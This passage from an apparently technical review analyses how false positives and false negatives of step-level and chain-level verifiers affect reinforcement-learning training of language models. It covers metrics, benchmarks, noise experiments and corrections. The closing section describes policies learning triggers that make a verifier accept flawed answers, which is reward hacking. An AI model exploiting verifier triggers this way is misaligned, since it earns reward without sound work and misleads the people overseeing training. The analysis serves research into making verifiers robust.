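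J does not change with the base rate as long as the kinds of chain within each group stay the same. But a test set with fewer sound chains often has harder problems, and error rates can depend on difficulty. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that rejected 49.0% of correct responses in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest quarter. The same verifier could therefore have a considerably different J on an easy test set than on a hard one.

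J also weights a percentage point of FPR and a percentage point of FNR equally. The running verifier has a J of 0.70, higher than AceMath's 0.59. If only 5% of 1,000 chains are sound and the published rates hold, AceMath would accept about 30 sound chains and 19 flawed ones. The running verifier would accept 45 sound chains and 190 flawed ones, giving the policy 15 more good examples and 171 more bad ones than AceMath would.

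A second comparison by Collot and colleagues has a similar result. It involves 1,000 responses, of which 200 are good. One judge accepted 50 of the good responses and 20 of the 800 bad ones, for a J of 0.225. The other accepted 40 good responses and no bad ones, for a J of 0.20. Collot and colleagues consider the first judge better because it is less conservative. That makes sense for comparing models, since its verdicts preserve slightly more of the difference between them. But if the judges were used as a source of reward, the first would reward ten more good responses than the second and also twenty bad ones.

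### F1 and the Matthews correlation

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and TPR. In counts, with TP for true positives, FP for false positives and FN for false negatives, it is:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

When sound chains are rare, a verifier that rejects every chain has high accuracy but an F1 of zero. However, F1 does not count true negatives, the flawed chains that a verifier correctly rejects. When sound chains are common, a verifier can have a high F1 while accepting every flawed chain.

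The Matthews correlation uses all four counts, with TN for true negatives:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The Matthews correlation coefficient is the ordinary correlation between the true labels and the verdicts when both are written as 0s and 1s. It is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to soundness. If the verifier accepts every chain, the formula becomes 0/0, which by convention counts as 0.

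The next table shows these measures for the two verifiers that tied at 90% accuracy on a test where 90% of the chains are sound.

| | Accepts everything | TPR 0.90, FPR 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| F1 | 0.947 | 0.942 |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 90% |
| J | 0 | 0.80 |
| Matthews correlation | 0 (by convention) | 0.62 |

F1 ranks the useless verifier slightly higher. Treating flawed chains as the positive class would reverse the ranking, giving the useless verifier an F1 of 0 and the other verifier 0.64. Macro-F1 averages the two versions, so it doesn't depend on which class is treated as positive, but like F1 it changes with the base rate. In the safety example, the more lenient judge had the higher macro-F1 (0.71 versus 0.68).

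The Matthews correlation is related to J by a simple formula. If a is the share of all chains that the verifier accepts, then:

MCC = J × √(p(1 − p) / (a(1 − a)))

When sound chains are rare and the verifier accepts many more chains than are sound, the square root is well below 1. For the running verifier, the correlation falls from 0.71 at a base rate of 60% to 0.36 at 5%, while J stays at 0.70. The correlation therefore reflects some of the loss of precision that J misses. In the comparison with 200 good responses, the judge that accepted no bad responses has a correlation of 0.41, and the judge with the higher J has 0.35. However, a change in the correlation during training could come from the verifier or from the policy's base rate, and the correlation alone is not enough to tell which.

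In the safety example, the two judges have nearly the same Matthews correlation, 0.43 for the stricter one and 0.42 for the more lenient one. The stricter judge has a much higher J, but the lenient one has higher accuracy.

Even when these measures agree, they can hide whether a verifier's errors come from accepting flawed chains or rejecting sound ones. Suppose a test has 500 sound and 500 flawed chains. One verifier accepts every sound chain and 150 of the flawed ones. Another accepts 350 of the sound chains and none of the flawed ones. Both have an accuracy of 85%, a J of 0.70 and a Matthews correlation of 0.73. F1 is higher for the verifier that accepts flawed chains, at 0.87 compared with 0.82. Yet 23% of the chains that verifier accepts are flawed, compared with none for the other.

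High accuracy can hide a verifier that accepts flawed chains because accuracy, like J and the Matthews correlation, does not depend on which group is called positive. Collot and colleagues list this symmetry as a requirement for a good measure. It is useful for comparing models, where either kind of error distorts the result. When a verifier's output is used as a reward, however, accepting a flawed chain affects the policy differently from rejecting a sound one, so the verifier's TPR and FPR need to be reported separately, along with the base rate of the test set.

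## How do errors on single steps add up to errors on whole chains?

A process reward model gives a ten-step chain ten scores, but training a policy on accept-or-reject rewards requires one decision per chain. The rule for combining the scores and the threshold for accepting a chain both affect how often the verifier accepts flawed chains.

### Combining the scores

Suppose nine steps score 0.95, one scores 0.10, and the threshold is 0.5.

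| Rule | Chain score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.865 | Accept |
| Minimum | 0.10 | Reject |
| Product | 0.06 | Reject |
| Last score | 0.95, or 0.10 if the bad step comes last | Depends on the order |

With the mean, good steps can make up for bad ones. Even if five of the ten steps scored 0.10, the mean would be 0.525 and the chain would pass. With the minimum, a chain passes only if every step clears the threshold. A single bad step also pulls the product down sharply, but the product shrinks as chains get longer, too. Fourteen steps at 0.95 each have a product of 0.49, so the verifier would reject the chain even though every step scored high.

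The right rule for combining step scores depends on what the scores mean. If each score is the probability that a step is valid given that all earlier steps are, the product is the probability that every step is valid. Many scores mean something else. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (Pisano and Navigli, 2026) describes how steps were labeled automatically in Math-Shepherd, a widely used training set. A language model continued a solution several times from a given step, and the label recorded how many continuations reached the right answer. If the model has a 60% chance of reaching the right answer from each step of a three-step chain, each step scores 0.6 and the product is 0.22, which counts the same uncertainty three times. The last step's score would be a better summary here, although it predicts a right answer rather than sound reasoning.

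Mistakes that the policy later corrects cause another problem. The answer no longer depends on the wrong step, so the chain can be sound, but the minimum and the product would still reject it. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, handle this by estimating two probabilities for each step: α, that the step breaks reasoning that was valid so far, and β, that it repairs reasoning that was not. If g is the probability that the reasoning is valid after step t, then:

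gₜ = gₜ₋₁(1 − αₜ) + (1 − gₜ₋₁)βₜ

The calculation starts from g₀ = 1. If β is always zero, g is the product of the (1 − α) terms, so using the product rule means assuming that errors are never repaired. Suppose α is 0.9 at step four of a ten-step chain and 0.02 at every other step. Without repairs, the chain ends with g = 0.08. If β is instead 0.8 at step five, the chain ends with g = 0.74 and passes.

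Existing training data may not prepare a model to recognize when a later step corrects an earlier error. Gan and colleagues point out that PRM800K's annotators stopped at the first error, so the steps after it have no labels.

### From step rates to chain rates

Under the minimum rule, every step must pass. Let s be the probability that the verifier accepts a valid step and f the probability that it accepts an invalid one. If its verdicts on different steps are independent, it accepts a chain of n steps, k of them invalid, with probability:

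sⁿ⁻ᵏ × fᵏ

The next table uses s = 0.98 and f = 0.30.

| Chain length | Sound chains accepted | Chains with one invalid step accepted | Chains with two invalid steps accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 82% | 25% | 8% |
| 40 steps | 45% | 14% | 4% |

A verifier that wrongly rejects only 2% of valid steps rejects more than half of sound forty-step chains. To accept 90% of those chains, it can wrongly reject no more than about one valid step in 380.

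For chains with one invalid step, the ratio of TPR to FPR is s/f, or about 3.3, at any length. By Bayes' rule, precision at a given base rate doesn't change with length either. The lower FPR at forty steps is therefore not a real gain, because TPR falls in the same proportion and leaves the policy with fewer of its good examples.

Independence here means that, once we know which steps are valid, the verdict on one step doesn't help predict the verdict on another. Without independence, the step rates only set limits on the chain rates. If the step rates hold at every position, the verifier could accept anywhere from 80% of sound ten-step chains (if no chain has more than one wrong rejection) to 98% (if all the wrong rejections fall on the same few chains). For ten-step chains with one invalid step, the FPR could be anywhere from 12% to 30%.

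### Real errors cluster

In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit and colleagues report error rates for both steps and whole solutions, so we can use their results to test the assumption. Their 200 solutions average 9.3 steps. The published percentages are consistent with 42 sound solutions and 158 flawed ones, and the flawed ones average 4.9 invalid steps. All four verifiers below date from 2025 or earlier.

| Verifier | Valid steps accepted | Invalid steps accepted | Sound solutions accepted (TPR) | Flawed solutions accepted (FPR) |
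|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 21% | 86% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98% | 56% | 98% | 41% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 86% | 98% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 90% | 78% | 56% | 22% |

If Claude Sonnet 4's errors on single steps were independent, it would have a TPR of about 79% and an FPR of about 5% on solutions of average length. The measured rates were 98% and 41%. Solutions vary in length and in their number of invalid steps, which explains part of the difference, but probably not an FPR eight times the prediction.

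One reason is that Pandit and colleagues count a step as invalid if it builds on an earlier error, even when its own algebra is correct. A verifier that misses the original error is likely to accept the steps that follow from it. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro stated a general claim but proved it for only one input. Another model, Seed-OSS-36B, accepted the step without mentioning the gap.

Repeated checks can share errors too. Pandit and colleagues had gpt-oss-20B grade each solution up to 16 times with little reasoning and took a majority vote on every step. The extra passes barely changed its score, but a single pass with much longer reasoning raised the score from 59.7 to 70.9.

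The process reward model in the last row shows a different pattern, accepting 78% of invalid steps but only 22% of flawed solutions, because it can reject a solution at any of several steps. For the same reason, it rejected 44% of sound solutions. Its percentages fit a total of 82 flawed solutions rather than 158, so it seems to have graded only part of the benchmark.

### ProcessBench and the first error

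Most published comparisons of process reward models use a different test. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, December 2024) contains 3,400 solutions written by twelve open models, for problems ranging from grade-school arithmetic (GSM8K) through MATH to two olympiad-level sets, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. A verifier has to identify the earliest step with an error or report that there is none. Zheng and colleagues chose the earliest error because it is debatable whether the steps after it count as correct. If step three wrongly finds x = 2 and step four calculates correctly with that value, step four is arguably both right and wrong.

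Three experts labeled each solution, and if they disagreed, the researchers brought in up to two more until three agreed. They discarded about 30% of the solutions for lack of agreement, which may have removed some of the hardest cases. They also chose the sample so that half of the solutions in each problem set had the right answer. Of these right-answer solutions, 3.5% contained an error on GSM8K and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. A perfect answer checker would therefore have an FPR of about 3% on the GSM8K solutions and 34% on the Omni-MATH solutions.

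The benchmark has two accuracies. One is the share of erroneous solutions in which the verifier finds the exact first error, and the other is the share of correct solutions that it accepts. The combined score is their harmonic mean:

score = 2 × (error accuracy × correct accuracy) / (error accuracy + correct accuracy)

Zheng and colleagues call this F1, but it differs from the usual F1, which combines precision and TPR. They chose it to penalize both verifiers that mark everything as wrong and verifiers that cannot detect errors. A verifier that accepts every solution would score zero on this metric, compared with 50% on balanced accuracy.

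Here are some results on OlympiadBench. The first three rows come from Zheng and colleagues and the other two from Pisano and Navigli.

| Verifier | First error found | Correct solutions accepted | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 35.1% | 69.9% | 46.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 31.0% | 94.1% | 46.7 |
| o1-mini | 80.2% | 95.6% | 87.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 55.7% | 85.5% | 67.5 |
| The same, plus planning data | 57.9% | 81.1% | 67.6 |

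The two Llama models have the same combined score, but one wrongly rejects 30% of correct solutions and the other 6%. The last two rows show a similar problem. After Pisano and Navigli trained the Qwen model further on planning puzzles, where software can grade each step exactly, it found more first errors but accepted fewer correct solutions, and its combined score hardly changed.

The extra training raised the Qwen model's average score over the four problem sets from 73.5 to 73.6. In *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards*, Pala, Sharma and colleagues (2025) trained PathFinder-PRM to classify a step's errors before scoring it, and the model averaged 69.5. All these models have about 7 billion parameters, so they don't show the best that current systems can do. The general reasoning model o1-mini had already scored 87.9 in 2024.

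A model can score well on ProcessBench and poorly on harder problems. On the same task of finding the first error, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but 37.3 on Hard2Verify, where GPT-5 scored 69.7.

#### Error accuracy is not TNR

A verifier's error accuracy can be far below its TNR, because it still rejects a flawed chain when it flags the wrong step. In *Hard2Verify*, when GPT-5 judged every step, it rejected 148 of the 158 flawed solutions, a TNR of 94%. The first step it flagged was the true first error in only 107 of the 158, an error accuracy of 68%. Subtracting the error accuracy from 100% would suggest an FPR of 32%, but the actual FPR was 6%. For Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, the TNR was 78% and the error accuracy was 28%.

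ProcessBench's error accuracies therefore give only an upper limit on the FPR. For the original Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B on OlympiadBench, the FPR is at most 44%. The accuracy on correct solutions is the TPR.

Someone who wants to know why a verifier rejects chains may still prefer the error accuracy, because a verifier can get a high TNR by rejecting most chains, whether or not they are flawed. On *Hard2Verify*, Skywork-PRM-7B rejected 96% of flawed solutions, but it found the first error in 5% of them and also rejected 82% of sound solutions.

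### PRMBench's combined score

*PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) tests verdicts on individual steps. The researchers took correct solutions from PRM800K and had GPT-4o rewrite most of them to contain particular kinds of error. The benchmark has 6,216 problems with 83,456 labeled steps. Volunteers checked a tenth of the problems and approved more than 92% of the changes.

Like macro-F1, the benchmark's score combines F1 for valid steps with F1 for invalid steps. Song and colleagues define it as a weighted sum, while Pisano and Navigli describe it as a simple average. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B has an F1 of 91.5 for valid steps and 39.4 for invalid ones, which average to 65.5.

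The score of 91.5 for valid steps is unremarkable. Only 2.1 of the 13.4 steps in an average solution are invalid, so a verifier that accepted every step would score about 91.

The score can also rank a more lenient verifier higher. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored 68.8 and GPT-4o scored 66.8, even though Gemini accepted 50% of invalid steps and GPT-4o accepted 42%. GPT-4o also had the higher step-level J (0.41 versus 0.39).

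Some steps labeled as errors in PRMBench are only redundant. They make a solution longer but not wrong, so a verifier that accepts them isn't accepting a flawed chain in the sense used here.

A verifier can choose right answers well even if it is bad at spotting invalid steps. Song and colleagues had seven process reward models each choose the best of eight solutions by multiplying the step scores. The models' average accuracies on MATH and OlympiadBench all fell between 72.7% and 75.1%, although their PRMBench scores ranged from 47.0 to 65.5. Math-Shepherd-7B, which had the lowest PRMBench score, chose right answers slightly more often than Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which had the highest. Choosing the best of eight requires only a ranking, so these accuracies don't measure how many flawed chains would pass a given threshold.

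### The threshold behind the published rates

Benchmarks often use the threshold that gives a model its highest combined score. Consider an invented verifier, scored by the harmonic mean of its TPR and TNR:

| Threshold | TPR | TNR | FPR | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 97% | 45% | 55% | 61 |
| 0.5 | 90% | 65% | 35% | 75 |
| 0.7 | 80% | 78% | 22% | 79 |
| 0.9 | 50% | 95% | 5% | 66 |

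Under the benchmark's rule, the threshold would be 0.7 and the published FPR would be 22%. The same model could have an FPR of 5% at a threshold that rejects half of the sound chains. The harmonic mean favors thresholds where the two rates are close together, regardless of how the verifier will be used.

Zheng and colleagues used this method for two Skywork models. They chose the threshold that scored best on GSM8K and applied it to all four problem sets. They also reported results using the best threshold for each set.

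| Model and problem set | Threshold chosen on | First error found | Correct solutions accepted | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-PRM-1.5B, Omni-MATH | GSM8K | 13.6% | 32.8% | 19.2 |
| Skywork-PRM-1.5B, Omni-MATH | Omni-MATH | 14.0% | 58.5% | 22.6 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B, OlympiadBench | GSM8K | 17.9% | 31.9% | 22.9 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B, OlympiadBench | OlympiadBench | 18.9% | 48.1% | 27.1 |

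Zheng and colleagues describe the new scores as slightly higher, but TPR changed much more, by 26 points for the smaller model. Each score is the harmonic mean of error accuracy and TPR, which stays close to the lower of the two, so it reflects little of the change in TPR. With an error accuracy of 14%, even a TPR of 100% would give a score of only 25.

The models accepted more correct solutions with the new thresholds, so these were evidently more lenient, yet the models also found slightly more first errors. Although a more lenient threshold can never raise the TNR, it can raise the error accuracy because the verifier flags fewer correct steps before it reaches the real error.

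Longer solutions could be one reason a threshold chosen on GSM8K was too strict elsewhere. Correct solutions average 5.1 steps on GSM8K and 8.7 on OlympiadBench. Skywork-PRM-7B accepted 82.9% of the correct GSM8K solutions, which implies that it accepted about 96% of valid steps if errors on different steps are independent. At that rate, it would accept about 73% of correct OlympiadBench solutions. It actually accepted 31.9%, so most of the drop must have come from something other than length, probably the harder problems.

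A new training method can also have much the same effect as a stricter threshold. Pisano and Navigli retrained a Qwen model on PRM800K to predict a graded score instead of a yes-or-no label. The model's Omni-MATH score rose from 44.3 to 53.2, and they recommend the method because of results like this. The share of first errors it found rose from 29.8% to 49.7%, but its TPR fell from 86.1% to 57.3%. Comparing the two versions at the same TPR would show how much of the gain came from more accurate grading and how much from stricter grading.

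## What do random false positives and false negatives do to training?

Random errors usually slow training without reversing it, provided the verifier accepts sound chains more often than flawed ones. How much they slow it depends on J, the difficulty of the problems and the training setup.

A verifier's errors are random if it rejects every sound chain with the same probability and accepts every flawed chain with the same probability. The policy can't learn to trigger these errors, unlike the exploitable errors behind reward hacking.

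### The learning signal

With a reward of 1 or 0, the average reward is TPR for a sound chain and FPR for a flawed one. GRPO subtracts the group mean, so only the difference between these averages, J = TPR − FPR, matters. Accepting an extra 10% of both sound and flawed chains would leave J unchanged.

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what this does in a large group. Let p be the share of the policy's chains for a problem that are sound, and a the share that the verifier accepts:

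a = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

σ = √(a(1 − a))

Subtracting a from each average reward and dividing by σ gives the expected advantages, which match Wen and colleagues' with TPR and FPR in place of α and β:

- sound chain: (TPR − a)/σ = (1 − p)J/σ
- flawed chain: (FPR − a)/σ = −pJ/σ

The gap between them is J/σ. For the example verifier (TPR 0.90, FPR 0.20) on a problem with 60% sound chains, the gap is 1.44, compared with 2.04 for a perfect verifier.

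To find out how p changes during training, Rad and colleagues treat the policy as choosing between a few kinds of solution, some sound and some flawed. In the simplest case, with one of each, p changes at the rate:

dp/dt = η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate. Every term except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction:

- If J is positive, the policy learns, and p rises towards 1.
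- If J is zero, the reward doesn't favor either kind of chain, and p changes only through sampling luck.
- If J is negative, the policy unlearns, and p falls towards 0.

If the policy never writes a sound chain for a problem, p stays at 0 even with a perfect verifier.

Rad and colleagues summarize what happens when J is positive as "rate, not fate", meaning that noise slows the policy's learning but doesn't change where it ends up. They estimate that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps needed. Their formula gives exactly double when half of the chains are sound and the two error rates are equal, but the delay is longer on hard problems. If 5% of chains are sound and both error rates are 0.25, the gap is 1.12, compared with 4.59 for a perfect verifier, so learning is about four times slower.

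### Why two verifiers with the same J can teach at different speeds

Consider two verifiers with a J of 0.80. One makes only false negatives and the other makes only false positives. These gaps are arithmetic from the formula, not experimental results:

| Verifier | Gap when 20% of chains are sound | Gap when 80% are sound |
|---|---|---|
| TPR 0.80, FPR 0 | 2.18 | 1.67 |
| TPR 1.00, FPR 0.20 | 1.67 | 2.18 |
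| Perfect | 2.50 | 2.50 |

The difference comes from σ, which is largest when the verifier accepts half of the chains. On the hard problem, the verifier with false negatives accepts 16% of chains and the one with false positives accepts 36%. Because 16% is further from half, the verifier with false negatives has a smaller σ and gives each accepted chain a larger advantage. On the easy problem, the acceptance rates are 64% and 84%, so the verifier with false positives has the smaller σ. The two gaps are equal when half of the chains are sound.

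At the same J, random false positives harm training more on problems the policy usually fails, while random false negatives harm it more on problems the policy usually solves. Some versions of GRPO don't divide by σ, so the gap is J itself and the two verifiers are equally good on average.

### Experiments with random errors

Rad and colleagues tested their predictions by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to write Python programs. They ran a test suite on each program, treated the result as correct, and flipped verdicts at random to set the error rates. They trained the model five times in each setting, for 1,410 steps per run, with groups of eight. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems on its first attempt.

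| J | FPR | FNR | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.70 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.16% |

The direction of learning changed around J = 0, as predicted. The collapse at −0.1 is surprisingly severe for a value so close to zero. Rad and colleagues suggest that a failing model may write longer responses. The training software gave a reward of 0 to any response over the length limit, so longer responses would add false negatives and lower J further. The runs were too short to show whether a policy trained with noise eventually catches up.

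At J = 0.3, the policy did 1.4 points better when all the errors were false negatives than when all were false positives. Rad and colleagues say this supports their analysis of late training, but that analysis implies that false positives should do less harm. In that analysis, once nearly all chains are sound, the share of flawed chains shrinks in proportion to 1/t² if there are no false negatives, but only 1/t if there are some.

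The gap formula explains the result better. At a solve rate of 12.8% and with large groups, the gap is 1.56 with only false negatives and 0.68 with only false positives. For groups of eight, the gaps are about 0.75 and 0.60. The verifier with false negatives accepts fewer than 4% of chains, so about 73% of its groups contain no accepted chain and provide no training signal. A small advantage for that verifier is therefore about what we should expect, although this calculation assumes every problem has the same solve rate.

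#### How much noise can training tolerate?

Several studies flip verdicts in both directions at the same rate, so J equals 1 minus twice the flip rate. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Lv and colleagues (2025), who flipped the rewards for 40% of questions, which gives an overall J of 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% without noise. At 50% flips, where J is zero, Qwen learned nothing. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30% flips, even though J was 0.4.

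Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems with three tests each, using the share of tests passed as the reward. In their main experiment, they sometimes inverted every test result for a group of programs. Without noise, the policy's average score near the end of training was 0.890. It stayed within one point (0.01) of that at flip rates up to 20% and within about two points at 30%, but fell substantially at 40%. The one- and two-point differences are smaller than the uncertainty. At a 20% flip rate, the 95% interval for the change in score runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

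Flipping individual results did more damage than inverting whole groups. With 10% flips, the policy's best score was 0.864 when Plesner and colleagues inverted all the results for one program at a time, and 0.854 when they flipped single tests. The best score was 0.891 when they inverted whole groups and 0.900 without noise. Most of these comparisons used only a few runs.

This difference also follows from how GRPO normalizes rewards. Inverting a whole group reverses the sign of every advantage but doesn't change its size. At a 10% flip rate, the policy gets the correct advantages 90% of the time and their opposites 10% of the time, which averages to 0.8 times the correct advantages. Flipping chains individually gives the same J but also moves the acceptance rate closer to half, which increases σ. On a problem with 10% sound chains and accept-or-reject rewards, the gap would be 3.33 without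 noise, 2.67 on average with group flips and 2.08 with individual flips.

Plesner and colleagues also redrew the noise each time a problem came up, so a wrong grade in one pass could be offset in another. A mistake in an answer key would mislead the policy on every pass.

#### Why some studies find larger losses

El Mansouri and colleagues found that random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending largely on the model. Gupta and Joshi attribute part of this to their training setup, which used a fixed number of passes through the data, a KL penalty and no ratio clipping. A KL penalty discourages the policy from moving away from a reference model, usually the model it started as. Ratio clipping limits how much one update can change the probability of a response. In a short test, restoring clipping raised the score under noise by about 6 points.

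The fixed budget matters because a slower learner will have learned less when training stops. The KL penalty matters because, in Rad and colleagues' analysis, the policy stops improving when the push from the reward balances the penalty's pull towards the reference model. A lower J weakens the push, so the policy stops closer to where it started. If the penalty is strong, the total improvement is roughly proportional to J/σ. Noise then lowers the final accuracy, and training for longer doesn't recover it.

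The harm from random errors can depend heavily on the optimizer. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to name the features behind an access-control decision, such as the user's role. For each of ten features, the noisy verifier had a 15% chance of misreading whether the model had cited it, so it made at least one error in about 80% of explanations. The model's true score fell from 0.731 to 0.678, while training without noise ended at an average of 0.871. In an earlier setup without gradient clipping, which limits the size of each update, the score fell to 0.083 under the same noise.

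These differences in setup explain why an error rate that is tolerable in one study can be harmful in another. They don't explain why Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at a J of 0.4, which is evidence against the claim that a positive J only slows learning.

Studies also disagree about which kind of random error is worse. According to Arunkumar and colleagues, Mitsuhashi and colleagues (2026) injected both kinds on GSM8K and found false negatives more damaging, whereas Rad found false positives more damaging. Problem difficulty could explain the disagreement. If a policy solves more than half of GSM8K's grade-school problems, false negatives do more harm under the formula. In Rad's experiment, the policy solved only about 13% to 21% of validation problems. Testing this explanation would require the solve rates on the training problems during training, because false positives can do more harm on a problem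 at first and false negatives can do more harm as the policy improves.

#### Learning from a reward with no information

One well-known result seems to contradict the prediction for J = 0. In research that Gupta and Joshi review, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards improved its MATH-500 accuracy by 21.4 points, nearly as much as the 29.1 points from correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. Researchers have proposed that ratio clipping strengthens behavior the Qwen model already had, that its pretraining data included the test problems, or that stronger models gain for some other reason. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the Qwen model could complete 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, which supports the pretraining data explanation.

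The dispute is unresolved. If random rewards can produce most of the improvement in Qwen models, a high score after noisy training is weak evidence that the policy learned from the verifier.

### What false negatives cost

A false negative withholds reward from a sound chain, and on hard problems that chain may be the only sound one in its group. Suppose 5% of a policy's chains for a problem are sound. With groups of eight and a perfect verifier, 34% of groups contain an accepted chain. If the verifier has an FNR of 40% and no false positives, only 22% do, so the policy has about a third fewer groups to learn from.

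On a problem where half of the chains are sound, the same FNR reduces the share of groups with both accepted and rejected chains only from 99% to 94%, but training still makes each wrongly rejected chain less likely.

Much of the evidence on real false negatives comes from work on TinyV, a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier that rechecks answers rejected by a rule-based checker. The same work included the audit mentioned earlier, in which over 38% of a rule-based checker's rejections were wrong. According to Gupta and Joshi, most of the wrong rejections came from differences in language, formatting or notation. These errors slowed early learning and lowered the final score from 54.46 with TinyV's corrections to 51.82 without them. Overall, TinyV added 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step take about 6% longer. Rejections caused by formatting aren't strictly random, since a policy can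 learn to avoid the formats that cause them.

A second verifier that rechecks rejected chains can also accept flawed ones that were correctly rejected. TinyV's FPR is unreported. Suppose a rule has a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0, and a second verifier accepts 90% of the sound chains it reviews and 10% of the flawed ones. Together they have a TPR of 0.98 and an FPR of 0.10. J rises from 0.80 to 0.88, but if only 5% of chains are sound, precision falls from 100% to 34%.

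Results from Cai and colleagues suggest such a tradeoff may matter in practice. They used TinyV to recheck some of a rule-based checker's rejections and trained four small models on the combined reward. Compared with training on the rule-based reward alone, average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 to 1.8 points for three models and rose by 0.4 points for the fourth. This conflicts with the gains reported for TinyV, and the two setups differ in ways that make it hard to identify the cause.

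### Correcting for known error rates

If the error rates are known, the trainer can compensate for them without changing the verifier. Cai and colleagues propose two ways to do this.

**Backward correction** changes the reward so that its average equals the true reward:

corrected reward = (reward − FPR) / J

With the verifier from the running example, an accepted chain gets a reward of (1 − 0.2)/0.7 = 1.14 and a rejected chain gets −0.2/0.7 = −0.29. A sound chain receives 1.14 with probability 0.9 and −0.29 with probability 0.1, so its average reward is 1. A flawed chain's average reward is 0.

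This requires both the FPR and the FNR, and it becomes unstable as J approaches zero. At a J of 0.1, the rewards for acceptance and rejection differ by 10, so one wrong verdict can greatly change the update.

**Forward correction** requires only the FNR. It replaces the advantage with a weight of FNR for an accepted chain and FNR − 1 for a rejected one. With the running example's verifier, these weights are +0.1 and −0.9. A sound chain has an average weight of 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. A flawed chain has an average weight of 0.2 × 0.1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = −0.70, which is −J. On average, the update only pushes down the probability of flawed chains, but sound chains become more likely as a result because probabilities sum to 1. The FPR affects the size of the update but not its direction, so the trainer doesn't need to know it.

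Neither correction works if the trainer applies it before GRPO's normalization. The backward correction, for example, shifts and rescales the rewards, and normalization exactly undoes both changes. Cai and colleagues therefore pass the corrected values directly to the update.

#### Estimating the rates

To estimate the FNR during training, Cai and colleagues send a random sample of rejected responses to TinyV and scale up the number it overturns. Suppose a rule accepts 600 responses and rejects 400, and TinyV overturns 8 of the 40 rejections it reviews. That implies about 80 false negatives and an FNR of 80/(600 + 80), or 12%. The method assumes that every response the rule accepted is correct and that TinyV's decisions are right. If TinyV wrongly accepts some responses, the estimated FNR will be too high.

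The forward correction is less sensitive to wrong estimates of the error rates than the backward correction. Cai and colleagues tested both with incorrect rates when the true FPR was 0.10 and the true FNR was 0.20. The forward correction's results barely changed when its FNR was wrong by up to 0.10. The backward correction did well when the rates were too low but worse when they were too high, because overestimating the rates makes the estimated J too small.

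The forward correction improved average accuracy by 1.4 to 2.4 points over the uncorrected checker when used with TinyV's estimates and a real rule-based checker. Gupta and Joshi report that El Mansouri and colleagues' correction gained up to 6.7 points in mathematics, using reward models whose error rates they had estimated from labeled examples.

#### When the errors aren't random

Both corrections assume the same error rates apply to every chain. Cai and colleagues broke this assumption by using an FPR of 0.20 throughout but an FNR of 0.05 for some answer formats and 0.45 for others. Uncorrected training reduced average accuracy from 20.3% to 17.6%, even though J was positive for every format. The backward correction raised it to 31.2% and the forward correction to 31.9%, so the assumption doesn't have to hold exactly.

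The forward correction failed in an experiment by Zhu and Kang (2026), which Gupta and Joshi also describe. The answer keys contained wrong answers taken from the model's own mistakes, and the correction didn't help even when it used the true noise rates. A likely reason is that J is negative on a question with a wrong key, because the checker rejects every right answer and accepts a wrong one that the model often gives. A single correction for the whole dataset still rewards that wrong answer, so the policy keeps learning it. Gupta and Joshi found no tests of either correction against false positives that a policy can learn to trigger.

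## Why do accepted flawed chains lead to reward hacking?

A policy can learn to write more of the flawed chains that a verifier accepts, because each one earns a reward. It also learns to stop writing any kind of sound chain that the verifier rejects. Training therefore tends to make false positives more common and false negatives rarer, as long as the errors depend on something the policy controls. Random errors don't, so they mostly just slow training.

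If a checker rejects every answer written as a fraction, and half of a policy's sound chains end in one, the FNR starts at 50%. Chains that end in a decimal get more reward, so the policy switches to decimals and the FNR falls towards zero. The policy still solves the problems but no longer writes answers as fractions. If the checker instead accepts every fraction, right or wrong, the policy switches to fractions. Its wrong answers then get as much reward as its right ones, and the FPR climbs towards 100%.

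In the second case, the fraction is a trigger, a feature that makes the verifier accept a chain whether or not it is sound. The policy can exploit a false positive if it can learn to produce the trigger.

### How a rare strategy spreads

Suppose a policy uses a wrong strategy in 1% of its chains and the verifier accepts it every time. Out of 1,000 chains, 10 use the strategy. Of the other 990, 396 (40%) are sound and 594 are flawed, and the verifier judges all 990 correctly. It therefore accepts 10 of the 604 flawed chains, so its FPR is 1.7% and its accuracy is 99%.

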